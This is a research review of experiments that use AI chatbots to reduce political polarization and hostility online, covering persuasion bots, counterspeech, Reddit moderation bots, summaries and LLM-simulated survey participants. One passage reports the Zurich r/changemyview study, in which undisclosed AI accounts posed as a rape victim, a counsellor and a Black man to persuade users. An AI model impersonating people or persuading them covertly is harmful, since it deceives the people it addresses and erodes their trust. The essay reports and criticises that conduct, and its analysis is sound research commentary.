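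Both styles of argument moderated people's opinions by the same amount, slightly over a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the control group. Only the listening bot made people warmer toward those who disagree with them, by 0.23 standard deviations relative to the control group and 0.55 relative to the blunt bot, which implies that the blunt bot left people colder than a chat about firefighters did. That harm did not appear on a second measure, in which people rated opponents on traits such as selfishness and intelligence. The ratings were of people who disagree on one issue, not of the other party, and Hruschka and Appel collected them only straight after the chat.

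The side the user argues also matters. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) assigned 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view. Most did so with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and the rest wrote an essay alone. Among those who used the chatbot, people who defended their own view, and so heard the opposing case from the bot, became less polarized in both feelings and opinions than people who argued against their own view, by about 0.2 standard deviations on each measure. The researchers had expected the opposite, because classroom research suggests that playing devil's advocate opens people's minds.

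Devil's advocates did better when the bot treated the exchange as a joint discussion rather than a debate. But overall, the chatbots did not reduce affective polarization more than essay writing did. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either method. One warning sign was that people who defended their own view against the bot ended up supporting democratic norms less than people who defended it in an essay.

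### Who sets the midpoint

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, gave a chatbot the more direct goal of persuading people to choose the middle of a seven-point scale on US support for Ukraine. The scale ran from stopping all support to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win, with keeping support at its current level in the middle. The experiment took place in December 2024 with 811 Americans, and GPT-4o had six minutes to persuade each person. Walter gave the bot each person's starting position and a list of fact-checked arguments for moving people toward the centre from either side.

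Polarization of opinion fell by about 20 percentage points compared with a control group, and the effect was still significant a month later. The control group had talked to a bot instructed to make them feel validated and more confident in their opinion, so the effect may be smaller when compared with no conversation. Most measures of feelings toward people on the other side barely changed, though participants said they understood such people better. This is roughly the opposite of Levy's result on Facebook, where feelings shifted and opinions did not, so success on one of these outcomes is weak evidence of success on the other.

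In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with two alternatives that used the same arguments. Some participants talked to a person who would earn a $1 bonus for moving them toward the middle, and others read a list of the arguments. All three methods brought people about 10 percentage points closer to the midpoint, with no significant difference between them. People enjoyed the chatbot more, but enjoyment did not predict how far they moved after Walter controlled for what they felt they had learned and how much they trusted the source. A page of text might therefore work as well as a chatbot for a company that only wants to moderate opinions.

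Calling this depolarization assumes that the middle of the scale is the right outcome. In an earlier version of the paper, Walter calls this choice debatable and gives two reasons for it. People tend to favour the status quo, and keeping the current level of support would have been the most common answer if the study had not screened out everyone who gave it. Neither reason shows that the policy was a good one. "The current level" also meant the level of US government support in December 2024, so if the government halved its support, a bot with the same instructions would argue for half as much.

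The immigration scale has a different problem. Its question was whether the US should admit fewer immigrants, and its midpoint was "in between", which is not a policy. Whoever writes the question decides what counts as moderate, and the user never sees the instruction. Walter suggests that public bodies such as the Library of Congress could run depolarizing chatbots, and warns that partisans or foreign governments could use the same technique to move people toward any view they chose.

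### How far a bot can stand in for a person

Conversations with bots and with people raise thermometer ratings by similar amounts. Ratings rose by 9 points after people talked with each other about a perfect day, and Democrats' ratings rose by 9.75 and 12 points after they talked with a Republican bot. The warmth fades in both cases, as it does after most one-off treatments, and neither kind of conversation reliably improves attitudes to democracy. Common ground seems to help in both, since the perfect-day conversation and the bot that agreed with the participant had the largest effects in their respective experiments.

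The similarity is a little suspicious, however. In the video calls, the treatment was learning that a likeable stranger really did support the other party, which is a small piece of evidence about that party. A bot has no party, and its likeability is evidence only of how someone instructed it. If people warm to the other side just as much after meeting a bot, the immediate rating may depend less on learning something true about opponents than contact researchers hope. Two people in conversation can also change their minds about each other, and each can get evidence that an opponent respects them, which a bot cannot provide.

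The participants also differ from a product's users. Researchers paid them to take part and told them what to talk about, and most had to finish a chat before they could finish the survey. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that people with entrenched views may never seek out a bot that challenges them. Lira Luttges and colleagues are more hopeful and imagine short chats inside news apps and social media platforms. They note that a bot is always available for another conversation. However, researchers have not yet tested whether repeated chats would build lasting warmth.

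These experiments also used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and a small version of GPT-5.2, all older than the models now in use. A newer model with the same instructions might portray Republicans more accurately, or it might make an inaccurate portrayal more convincing. Warmth will probably still rise quickly and fade quickly, because it also does so after human conversations and other short treatments. Each figure for how far a bot strayed from real party members applies to one model and one set of questions, so a company should measure again whenever it changes either.

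If a company adds an out-party chatbot to its app, the evidence suggests that users who complete a conversation will feel 4 to 12 points warmer toward the other party immediately afterward and about one point warmer after a week, with no detectable effect after a month. If one user in twenty completed a conversation, the average gain across all users after a week would be about a twentieth of a point, far too small for any of these experiments to detect.

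## AI in live discussions: replies, summaries and private messages to hostile users

In a live discussion, an AI system deals with people who may be arguing, often in front of an audience, whereas people in the paid chatbot conversations had agreed to talk politics with a bot and nobody else was reading. Researchers have tested systems that answer hateful posts, message rude users privately, summarise threads and suggest politer wording. Several of these improved the conversation at the time, but there is much less evidence that people behaved better afterwards. Few of the experiments measured affective polarization, and many of the hostile comments were racist or just rude, with no connection to party politics.

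### Answering hateful posts in public

*Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues, 2021), the best-known human precedent, studied 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets. Within a day, accounts run by the researchers replied to a random 60% of these users. Some replies appealed to empathy, for instance by saying that such language hurts African Americans. Others warned that friends and family could see the tweet, or used a funny animal picture to tell the user to stop.

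Only empathy had a significant effect. It made users 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet. Over the next four weeks they also posted 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets, a fall of 0.10 standard deviations that just missed significance. However, they posted about 92 fewer tweets overall, and the xenophobic share did not change significantly, so some may simply have tweeted less after a stranger rebuked them.

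An overlapping team tested the idea again on 2,102 tweets from users in the United States. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, found that such replies raised deletions from 5.1% to 8.7% but did not significantly change what users posted over the next four weeks. Of the 418 answers they received, 13 were apologetic, and 180 repeated the hostile message or attacked the account that had replied. The replies also affected the audience, as likes for the average hateful tweet fell from about 2.0 to 0.9. The extra deletions were too few to explain this drop unless the additional deleted tweets were unusually popular.

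A language model can write a different reply to every post. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether tailoring replies this way helps, using 2,664 people who had posted hateful content on X. Some received one of a few standard messages, and others received a reply that Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had tailored to their post. Both kinds of message had an empathetic version and a warning version. The table gives the averages for the following two weeks.

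| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Later hateful posts per user | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Standard empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Standard warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

The standard warning reduced hateful posts by about one per user, and the tailored warning did significantly worse than the standard one. People who received tailored empathy were less likely to delete their post than people who received no reply. But Bär and colleagues made 18 main comparisons. Four were significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. The results are reasonable evidence that tailoring brought no large benefit, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

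Tailored replies can look better when researchers judge the text itself. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) compares replies by their perceived quality. A company that chose replies this way might well pick tailored ones, although on X they did no better than a standard warning at changing what people posted.

In Poland, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) studied how replies to hateful tweets affected the audience rather than the author (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*). They posted 753 replies written by GPT-4 under tweets that attacked Ukrainian refugees. Original tweets with at least ten further views received 23% fewer likes per view than similar tweets without a reply. The difference was not significant for tweets with at least 100 views, or for hateful tweets that were themselves replies. This is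 weak evidence, but it is consistent with the fall in likes that Gennaro and colleagues found.

### Private conversations with toxic users on Reddit

Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Taming toxic talk*, tried longer, private conversations. They approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, Reddit's topic communities, and seven agreed. Two of the seven subreddits were about India, and the others covered subjects such as cute animals, social skills and the future, so the study did not directly test hostility between political parties.

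The researchers looked for users who had posted a comment that moderators had removed and that the Perspective API had rated as highly toxic. They invited 7,393 of these users, through the moderators' message system, to talk to a chatbot without pay. The 893 who agreed, or 12%, then entered either a control group, which heard nothing more, or one of five treatment groups. The bots ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4, and could see the removed comment. In the first wave, from August to December 2023, there were three styles:

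- Default: the bot tried to help the user understand why the comment was inappropriate.
- Narrative: it used stories to make the same point.
- Normative: it appealed to the community's rules and norms.

Many users found these bots condescending and became defensive. For the second wave, which ended in April 2024, the researchers made the bots more casual and stopped opening with the removed comment. They tested two new first questions:

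- Productive conversations: the bot asked what makes an online conversation productive or unproductive.
- Not proud: it asked about something the user had done online and was not proud of.

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the invitation | 20% | 9% |
| Conversations with self-reflection | 12% | 34% |
| Conversations with hostility | 29% | 11% |

Across both waves, about a fifth of the 553 conversations contained some reflection. One user said they had grown up believing that anyone who doesn't push back loses. Another promised to spread less toxicity. Not all reflection was remorseful. One participant said they enjoyed venting from the safety of a keyboard. Most conversations were short, with a median of three messages from each side.

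Better bots explain only part of the improvement between waves. The second invitation no longer mentioned the removed comment, and fewer than half as many people accepted it, so the angriest users may have stayed away. If everyone who accepted had gone on to chat, 1,000 invitations in the second wave would have produced only a few more reflective conversations than in the first (about 31, up from 24) but far fewer hostile ones (about 10, down from 58).

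Foote and colleagues then compared users' behaviour in the four weeks before and after the removed comment. They measured the average toxicity of each user's comments, the share that were toxic, and how much the user posted. They also checked whether moderators removed further comments and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. No outcome differed significantly from the control group for any of the five styles, or for all five combined.

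### Why good conversations did not become better conduct

Foote and colleagues find it a compelling explanation that the users who had good conversations with the bots rarely posted toxic comments anyway. Users with a more toxic history were more likely to be hostile to the bots. If so, the bots' good conversations were mostly with people who had little toxic behavior to reduce.

The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. If the fifth of users who reflected had posted 25% fewer toxic comments and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 5%, which would be hard to detect with 893 people divided among two control groups and five treatments. But the researchers compared reflective users with the rest and found no meaningful difference in how their behaviour changed, so there is no evidence of such a benefit.

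Some users may have said what they thought the moderators wanted to hear, since the invitation arrived soon after the moderators had removed their comment. Others were probably sincere but already knew that their behaviour was wrong, and called it "toxic" themselves, so explaining the problem again would not have helped much. Many said that other people had provoked them, and a private conversation with a bot that never got angry would not stop others from insulting them in public. This explanation seems at least as plausible as insincerity, although the experiment tested neither.

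Judged by the transcripts alone, the second-wave bots were almost three times as successful as the first-wave bots, but neither wave produced a detectable improvement on the measures of conduct.

### Rewording a message before anyone reads it

An AI assistant can suggest wording when someone is about to write something hostile. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) set up online chats between pairs of Americans who disagreed about gun laws, with 1,574 participants in all. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, offered one person three alternatives to the message they had just written, on every other turn. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of these, edit them or keep the original, and accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the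 time.

When people had received at least one suggestion, their partners rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher and scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", meaning willingness to respect opponents' views and hear them out. The effect on reciprocity was about 6 points in chats long enough for four suggestions, but only 44% of participants were in chats that long. People who used the assistant had a similar gain in reciprocity but did not rate the conversation any higher. Views on gun laws changed no more than in unassisted chats, and no effect remained after nearly three months.

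Democratic reciprocity is close to the respect between opponents that Rostbøll thinks democracy needs, so for some purposes it is a better outcome measure than a thermometer rating. But the partner saw only the final message and felt understood partly because of words a model had supplied. They might feel differently if they knew this.

Better-worded political messages also get better replies. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used a language model to vary political messages shown to people in the United States and Britain. Combining reasons, a better tone and willingness to compromise made a high-quality response 1.6 to 2 times as likely. Political attitudes again stayed the same.

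### Adding arguments and summarising threads

Other systems change what people read in a discussion without editing anyone's messages. *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) tested a bot that supplies missing arguments. Groups of four or five people spent ten minutes in a chatroom discussing whether to use AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the conversation with a list of arguments the researchers had compiled from a survey of 66 experts. The bot then picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it. The researchers had written the explanations of the arguments in advance, so the model only identified which arguments were missing.

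In the first experiment, with 1,786 people, groups with the bot mentioned 16.2 distinct arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. The second experiment, with 2,611 people, also tested the effect of disclosure:

| How the bot appeared | Distinct arguments per group |
|---|---|
| No bot | 15.4 |
| Participant | 16.2 |
| AI participant | 16.4 |
| Moderator | 17.4 |
| AI moderator | 16.6 |

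Labelling the bot as AI made no significant difference to the number of arguments each person used. But the labelled bot did slightly worse than the unlabelled one, and the study could have missed a small negative effect of disclosure. The bot made three suggestions, and the groups gained only one or two arguments. Because Vuk and colleagues counted an argument even when someone merely responded to it, much of that gain may consist of people answering the bot.

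The bot did not make participation more equal. In the second experiment, people in all four bot conditions felt they had less opportunity to contribute, and in three of the four they thought the discussion represented people's views less well. The researchers had expected the opposite. So a discussion can cover more arguments while its participants feel less well represented.

Summaries involve a similar trade-off. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in simulated social media feeds. People who saw AI summaries of the discussion wrote better comments, and the summaries did not systematically increase toxicity or negative emotion. But people engaged less with the threads, and their comments became closer in meaning to the summary.

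A platform may care most about the lost engagement, but the growing resemblance could matter more for public debate. If a summary leaves out an unpopular argument, fewer people may raise it. When one model summarises every thread on a platform, the same omission could recur in thousands of discussions. Toxicity scores would not reveal this, and measured comment quality might even improve.

The form of a summary also affects how readers respond to a discussion. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated threads with two kinds of summary. Summaries that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed or disagreed made people conform more to the majority. Written summaries made polarized threads look balanced and led people to change their opinions less. Readers who saw only written summaries could underestimate how divided the commenters were.

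### What research on counter-messaging predicted

The disappointing result on Reddit was foreseeable from a close reading of the experiments with human-run accounts. On Twitter, appeals to empathy got some people to delete a tweet but had little clear effect on what they posted later. The bots on Reddit held patient conversations instead of sending a single tweet, but this did not solve the problem. The earlier experiments also gave little reason to expect remorse, and if anything the bots got more of it than the human-run accounts had.

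In Hangartner and colleagues' earlier experiment, empathy worked best and warnings had no significant effect, but in Bär and colleagues' experiment a standard warning worked best. The model cannot fully explain the difference, because the standard empathy messages, inspired by the earlier study, also failed. Bär and colleagues suggest that X had become more hostile in the meantime. Chance may also explain the difference, since most of the effects were small. Either way, a company should not assume that the message that worked best on one platform in one year will work best on other platforms or in later years.

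Counter-messaging studies mostly tracked the offending post and the person who wrote it, which made sense when the treatment was a single reply. They therefore provided little evidence about effects on the rest of the discussion. A system that takes part in every thread can also change how many people join in, which arguments they use and whether they feel represented.

### Testing on people who have not agreed

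An experiment on the subreddit r/changemyview brought the question of consent to public attention in April 2025. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. They did not tell the users or the moderators. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as people including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

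The researchers acknowledged breaking the community's rule against AI comments and apologised. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The moderators complained to the university. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University said it had damaged the community, whose members could no longer be sure they were talking to people. That doubt grows as AI-written comments spread across Reddit. A statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database said the bots had wronged the marginalised groups they impersonated.

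The university's ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish.

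Research ethics allows some studies without prior consent. An interviewee in the Swiss research magazine Horizons gives the usual conditions: the risk is low, no other method would work, the knowledge gained justifies the study, and the researchers tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs the agreement of whoever runs it. The Zurich team did not have that agreement, and it is hard to see how invented stories of sexual violence could be low risk.

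Bär and colleagues did not ask for consent beforehand either. They argued that X's users consent to public replies when they accept its terms of service. They informed participants afterwards, and 15 then opted out. Their treatment was much milder, and there is a stronger case for answering a hateful post than for deceiving people who came for an honest argument. But users who agree to hear from other users have not agreed to take part in an experiment. The accounts had ordinary names and posted about sunsets, so people could not easily tell that a model had written some of the replies.

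Foote and colleagues obtained consent from both moderators and users, but only 12% of the people they invited were willing to talk. Their results apply to that group, who may not be the people a platform most needs to reach. Companies testing an AI intervener face the same choice between asking for consent and reaching a wider range of users. For a bot that posts in public, a reasonable compromise is to get the moderators' agreement, tell members that a trial is under way, label the bot and randomize which threads it joins. Vuk and colleagues' results suggest that the label need not ruin such a trial, although their participants had signed up for a study.

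Hiding that the bots were bots would also make the results less useful to a company that plans to label its bot. Some of the 137 deltas may have depended on life stories that the bots made up, and a labeled bot cannot tell such stories.

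## Judging success by tone or by a model's forecast: Reddit after ChatGPT, and rewritten headlines

Surveying the people who read a discussion is slow and expensive, and many of them will not answer. It is cheaper to score the text with software or ask a language model to predict how people would respond. A study of Reddit comments and another of rewritten headlines show how much each method can mislead, although both methods have some use before a real experiment.

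### Reddit's largest political forum

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, studied the subreddit r/politics around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used software to score 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people for several properties:

- Slant: they counted phrases that one party had used more than the other in Congress in 2021. "Gun violence" made a comment more liberal and "gas prices" made it more conservative, on a scale from −1 to +1.
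- Hostility: they measured how close the words of a comment were, on average, to the word "hate", treating words that occur in similar contexts as close.
- Toxicity: a classifier estimated the share of human raters who would call the comment toxic.
- Likely help from a language model: they recorded the comment's length, its passive verbs, how predictable its wording was to GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model), and the probability that a person wrote it, according to an OpenAI detector.

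To allow for seasonal changes, the researchers compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Relative to the year before, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 points to the left, and those by conservative-leaning authors 0.0026 points to the right. Hostility fell by about 0.004 in both groups and toxicity by about 0.002.

Wang and colleagues attribute the combination to the sycophancy of language models. A user who pastes a liberal post into ChatGPT and asks for a reply will probably get a polite one that endorses the post. Such replies reinforce a shared view between people on the same side and soften disagreement across party lines. Wang and colleagues found both patterns in replies they classed as model-assisted, and the reinforcement was stronger.

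The explanation is plausible, but the measures behind it are weak. Counting phrases doesn't distinguish agreeing with a post from discussing the same subject, so someone who attacks "voter ID laws" in reply to a Republican adds to the count of Republican phrases. Wang and colleagues compared their slant scores with seven other classifiers of political text, and the strongest correlation was only about 0.03.

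A more obvious problem is the detector, which gave the typical comment a 17% chance of being written by a person, although three of the four periods came before ChatGPT existed. Wang and colleagues classed the lowest-scoring 30% of comments as model-assisted. One comment in their sample was known to come from ChatGPT because its author said so. It scored 13%, close to the typical comment, so it would probably have counted as human.

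### A divergence that may come from the labels

A flaw in the before-and-after comparison probably explains most of the divergence between the groups. The table, calculated from Wang and colleagues' estimates, shows each group's average slant relative to autumn 2021. Positive numbers mean a more conservative slant.

| Authors | Sept–Nov 2021 | Dec 2021–Feb 2022 | Sept–Nov 2022 | Dec 2022–Feb 2023 |
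|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | 0 | +0.0029 | +0.0043 | +0.0042 |
| Conservative-leaning | 0 | −0.0029 | −0.0020 | −0.0023 |

Neither group moved by more than 0.0003 after ChatGPT's release (last column). The divergence appears only because both groups had moved toward the centre the previous winter and did not do so again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the earlier seasonal pattern, not an absolute divergence.

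Regression to the mean is a simple explanation for the earlier movement. Wang and colleagues labelled authors as liberal or conservative from what they posted between June and November 2021, a period that includes the whole first column. Someone who posted twice that autumn and happened to mention gas prices would be labelled conservative. Since at least half of all comments score zero for slant, that person's later comments would usually look more moderate even if their views hadn't changed.

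It should be strongest among people with the most extreme labels and among people who post rarely, because a label based on a few comments is unreliable. The estimates fit this pattern. The supposed effect on liberals was 0.0082 for less active authors and 0.0022 for active ones. It was 0.0146 for the third of liberals with the most extreme scores and 0.0007 for the most moderate third.

Wang and colleagues instead take the larger effect on less active authors as a sign that these people were using ChatGPT, since their writing seemed to become longer and more machine-like. But that change also depends on the comparison with the previous winter. Between autumn 2022 and the following winter, the average length of their comments changed by less than a fifth of a word, and the detector rated the comments as slightly more human.

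Wang and colleagues also ran a placebo test that treated November 2021 as ChatGPT's release date. Such a test should find almost no effect, but this one found shifts of 0.0033 and 0.0030 toward the centre, as large as the main result, in a period without ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues take these shifts as evidence that the forum was not already polarizing.

### Civil comments and warm feelings

This problem does not affect the fall in hostility, because the labels concerned slant, not tone. Hostility scores were steady through the first winter and fell in the second. Hostility fell by only about 0.03 standard deviations and toxicity by about 0.006, the latter significant only at the 10% level. If 1,000 people rated an average comment, about two fewer would call it toxic.

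Wang and colleagues make the change in toxicity sound larger by comparing it to moving a median comment to the 20th percentile. The change spans that many percentiles only because the scores are crowded near zero. Half the comments score 0.003 or less, so a tiny change can move a comment past many others without any reader noticing.

ChatGPT may have caused the fall in hostility, but a comparison of two winters cannot rule out other changes on the forum. The fall was larger among active authors, whose writing showed fewer signs of help from a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments encouraged everyone else to be polite. They could be right, but the same pattern would appear if something unrelated to ChatGPT had calmed the forum.

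They also describe the fall as a decline in affective polarization, which does not follow because they did not ask anyone how they felt about Democrats or Republicans. They acknowledge that text cannot show whether users themselves became less hostile, so they cannot draw the conclusion in their title. Tone toward opponents also did not improve more than tone toward allies. Conservatives' hostility scores fell by 0.0055 in replies to liberals and 0.0058 in replies to other conservatives. This change is better described as a general increase in politeness.

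The hostility score could also be higher for a calm comment about racism than for a sneer at the other party, because words such as "racist" and "intolerance" lie close to "hate". Toxicity classifiers are better at finding insults, and a ranker can use them to move abuse lower in a feed.

### Chatbots that pull hardliners toward the centre

In a March 2026 *Financial Times* analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested popular chatbots with tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and society. The results seem to contradict the claim that language models drive people apart. Grok steered conversations toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the centre-left. All of them nudged hardliners on both sides away from extreme positions and almost never agreed with conspiracy theories such as a link between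 vaccines and autism. The pull toward the centre remained when the chatbots had information about a user's politics and after Burn-Murdoch allowed for sycophancy.

Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, describes this work as a simulation. It is therefore evidence about which way chatbots push people, but not about whether people's views changed or for how long. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" by the standards of social science.

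Both findings could be true, because people use chatbots in different ways. Someone who privately asks whether an election was rigged will probably get a moderate answer based on expert opinion. Someone who asks for help replying to a post on r/politics wants text to publish, and can reject drafts until one makes the point they had in mind. The same model could moderate the first person's views and supply the second with partisan comments. Even a sycophantic chatbot could moderate a hardliner's views, since it can lean toward their position and still stop well short of it.

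The chatbots had also changed between the two analyses. Wang and colleagues studied the first three months after ChatGPT's release, and Burn-Murdoch tested models more than three years later. But given the problem with the labels, there may be little divergence on Reddit to reconcile with Burn-Murdoch's results. Neither analysis measured warmth toward the other party, and Walter's persuasion experiments suggest that this warmth can stay much the same while opinions move to the middle.

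### Rewriting headlines for the other side

Researchers can avoid the limits of scoring text by having a language model forecast people's reactions, since it can answer the same survey questions as a person would. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested such forecasts against real readers. From 20 opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, they chose the ten that a separate group of conservatives had trusted least. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite these to seem less biased to conservatives.

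In the first experiment, o3-mini could only replace emotional words with milder ones. In a headline that called Donald Trump's "attack" on the Civil Rights Act a "license to discriminate", it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission". In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences to suit a conservative style of communication. It described the policy as "viewed as permitting discrimination", which turned the writer's accusation into a report of what others think.

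Each participant read all ten headlines with their short descriptions, some original and some rewritten, but never both versions of the same headline. They rated on seven-point scales how trustworthy each headline was, whether it told the whole story, and how open they were to considering its perspective. At the end, they rated its bias against their own side. The first experiment had 176 conservatives, and the second had 176 conservatives and 172 liberals.

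Feroz and Kunst then repeated both experiments with simulated participants. They gave o3-mini each real participant's age, gender, race, party and scores on several attitude scales, and told it to answer the questions as that person. Each simulated participant saw the same versions of the headlines as the person it was based on. The table compares the results for conservatives, in scale points.

| Outcome | Milder words: people | Milder words: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
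|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived bias | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 |
| Openness to the perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 |

Milder words had no significant effect on real conservatives. Reframing improved all four ratings and did not alienate liberals, who also found the reframed headlines slightly more trustworthy, by 0.16 points.

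These are modest improvements in how people received ten headlines from one outlet. Feroz and Kunst did not measure warmth toward Democrats, and they note that people can trust a headline more without changing their minds about the issue. The reframing may also have changed more than tone. When another group of conservatives compared the versions side by side, they judged that factual claims had changed 38% of the time, against 24% for the milder wording. The effects held when Feroz and Kunst controlled for how similar in meaning raters found each pair. A rewrite that makes a false headline more acceptable would do harm, so a publisher would need to check the facts before using a rewrite.

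### How the model overestimated its own success

Among the simulated participants, milder wording had the intended effect on every measure. A newsroom relying on this result would have adopted rewrites that didn't work, on apparently strong evidence. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, produced the same false result.

For reframing, the model predicted the direction of the effects correctly. But it overestimated the fall in perceived bias among conservatives by a factor of 2.5, and the gain in trustworthiness by a factor of only 1.2, a difference that chance could explain. An evaluator cannot fix this by scaling forecasts down. Dividing the forecast for milder words by 1.2 would still leave a predicted gain in trustworthiness of about 0.22 points, while the measured gain was 0.05 and not distinguishable from zero.

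The models were also wrong about who would respond. All six predicted that reframing would do more for people who identified strongly with their political side, but among real readers the strength of that identification made no detectable difference. Reframing worked best on people who distrusted the media. Three of the models predicted that liberals would react badly, which did not happen. A publisher that relied on these forecasts might have aimed the rewrites at the wrong conservatives, or dropped them to avoid upsetting liberals.

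One result suggests that the simulations were so sensitive to wording because they took little account of whether a topic was already familiar from the news. Among real conservatives, an increase of one standard deviation in familiarity raised trust in a headline by 0.87 points. Among the simulated conservatives, who had been given the same familiarity scores, it raised trust by only 0.03 points.

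Human ratings can be similarly misleading. A separate group of 100 conservatives saw the original and milder headlines side by side and rated the milder ones less biased (59.4 against 63.1 on a 100-point scale). Readers who saw only one version did not notice a difference. Asking people to compare two drafts can therefore show that one is milder without showing that it will affect readers.

Newer models may forecast better, but that is not guaranteed. GPT-5, among the newest of the six, overestimated the effects of reframing more than any other model did on three of the four outcomes. Feroz and Kunst also cite a project by Cui, Li and Zhou that used language models to repeat 156 psychology experiments. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects, a respectable record for predicting whether a treatment works at all. They reproduced only 46–63% of the interactions (cases where an effect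 depends on another factor, such as the type of person), which is a poor record for predicting whom it works on. They also generally exaggerated the size of the effects.

### Simulated conversations between the parties

Researchers also use language models to simulate whole conversations. In *A Natural Language Agentic Approach to Study Affective Polarization*, Malvicini, Gajewska and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to create 77 pairs of agents, each with one Republican and one Democrat. They followed the design of Rossiter and Carlson's experiment with human participants. Each pair exchanged short messages about the meaning of life and, separately, about immigration. The agents answered feeling-thermometer questions before and after.

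The Democratic agents' warmth toward Republicans rose by 6.4 points after the non-political conversation and 6.0 after the political one. The Republican agents' warmth toward Democrats rose by only 1.0 and 1.1, and the typical Republican agent's rating did not change. So the simulation reproduced the general finding that talking to an opponent raises warmth, but it did not show an advantage of neutral topics over political ones. Malvicini and colleagues draw that advantage from research on people, and Santoro and Broockman found it in their video calls.

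Another of their simulations gave less believable results. An agent with no party read a discussion among ten Republican agents about a climate tweet by Joe Biden. In 64% of 50 runs, the agent's own ratings of the parties then qualified it as a Republican supporter. Real people rarely change sides so easily, and even X's feed algorithm did not change users' party identification.

Malvicini and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of a research tool, and say that the agents' answers about their own feelings still need systematic comparison with human data. That comparison should include a control group of agents that answer the questions twice without talking to an opponent, and it should cover each party separately, since an average of 6 and 1 would hide the imbalance. It should also include treatments that failed on people. Feroz and Kunst learned most from the treatment that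 had no effect, and a model that predicts some improvement from every treatment will look accurate if researchers test it only on those that worked.

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) describes a more thorough check, which compared 30 simulated 30-day runs of a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, with 30 real periods of the same length. The researchers used a model without the usual safety training because standard models tend to be too polite and agreeable to simulate real arguments.

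The simulation roughly matched the real numbers of users and new posts, but this is limited evidence of realism because Tomašević and colleagues had set the forum's size and growth using other periods of Voat data. The simulation reproduced tone less well. Its opening posts were much more toxic than real ones, while the comments beneath them were less toxic. An evaluator who used this forum to test a moderation bot would find too little hostility in the replies, where such a bot would do much of its work.

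### What to use before a real test

Toxicity scores are useful for checking an AI system's own messages before anyone reads them, and for finding abusive threads for a person to review. They can also serve as an outcome measure if the aim is only to reduce abuse, which many users would welcome whether or not they came to like the other party. The slant scores used on Reddit are too crude even for sorting individual comments, because most comments contain none of the phrases the scores look for, and those that do may be criticising them.

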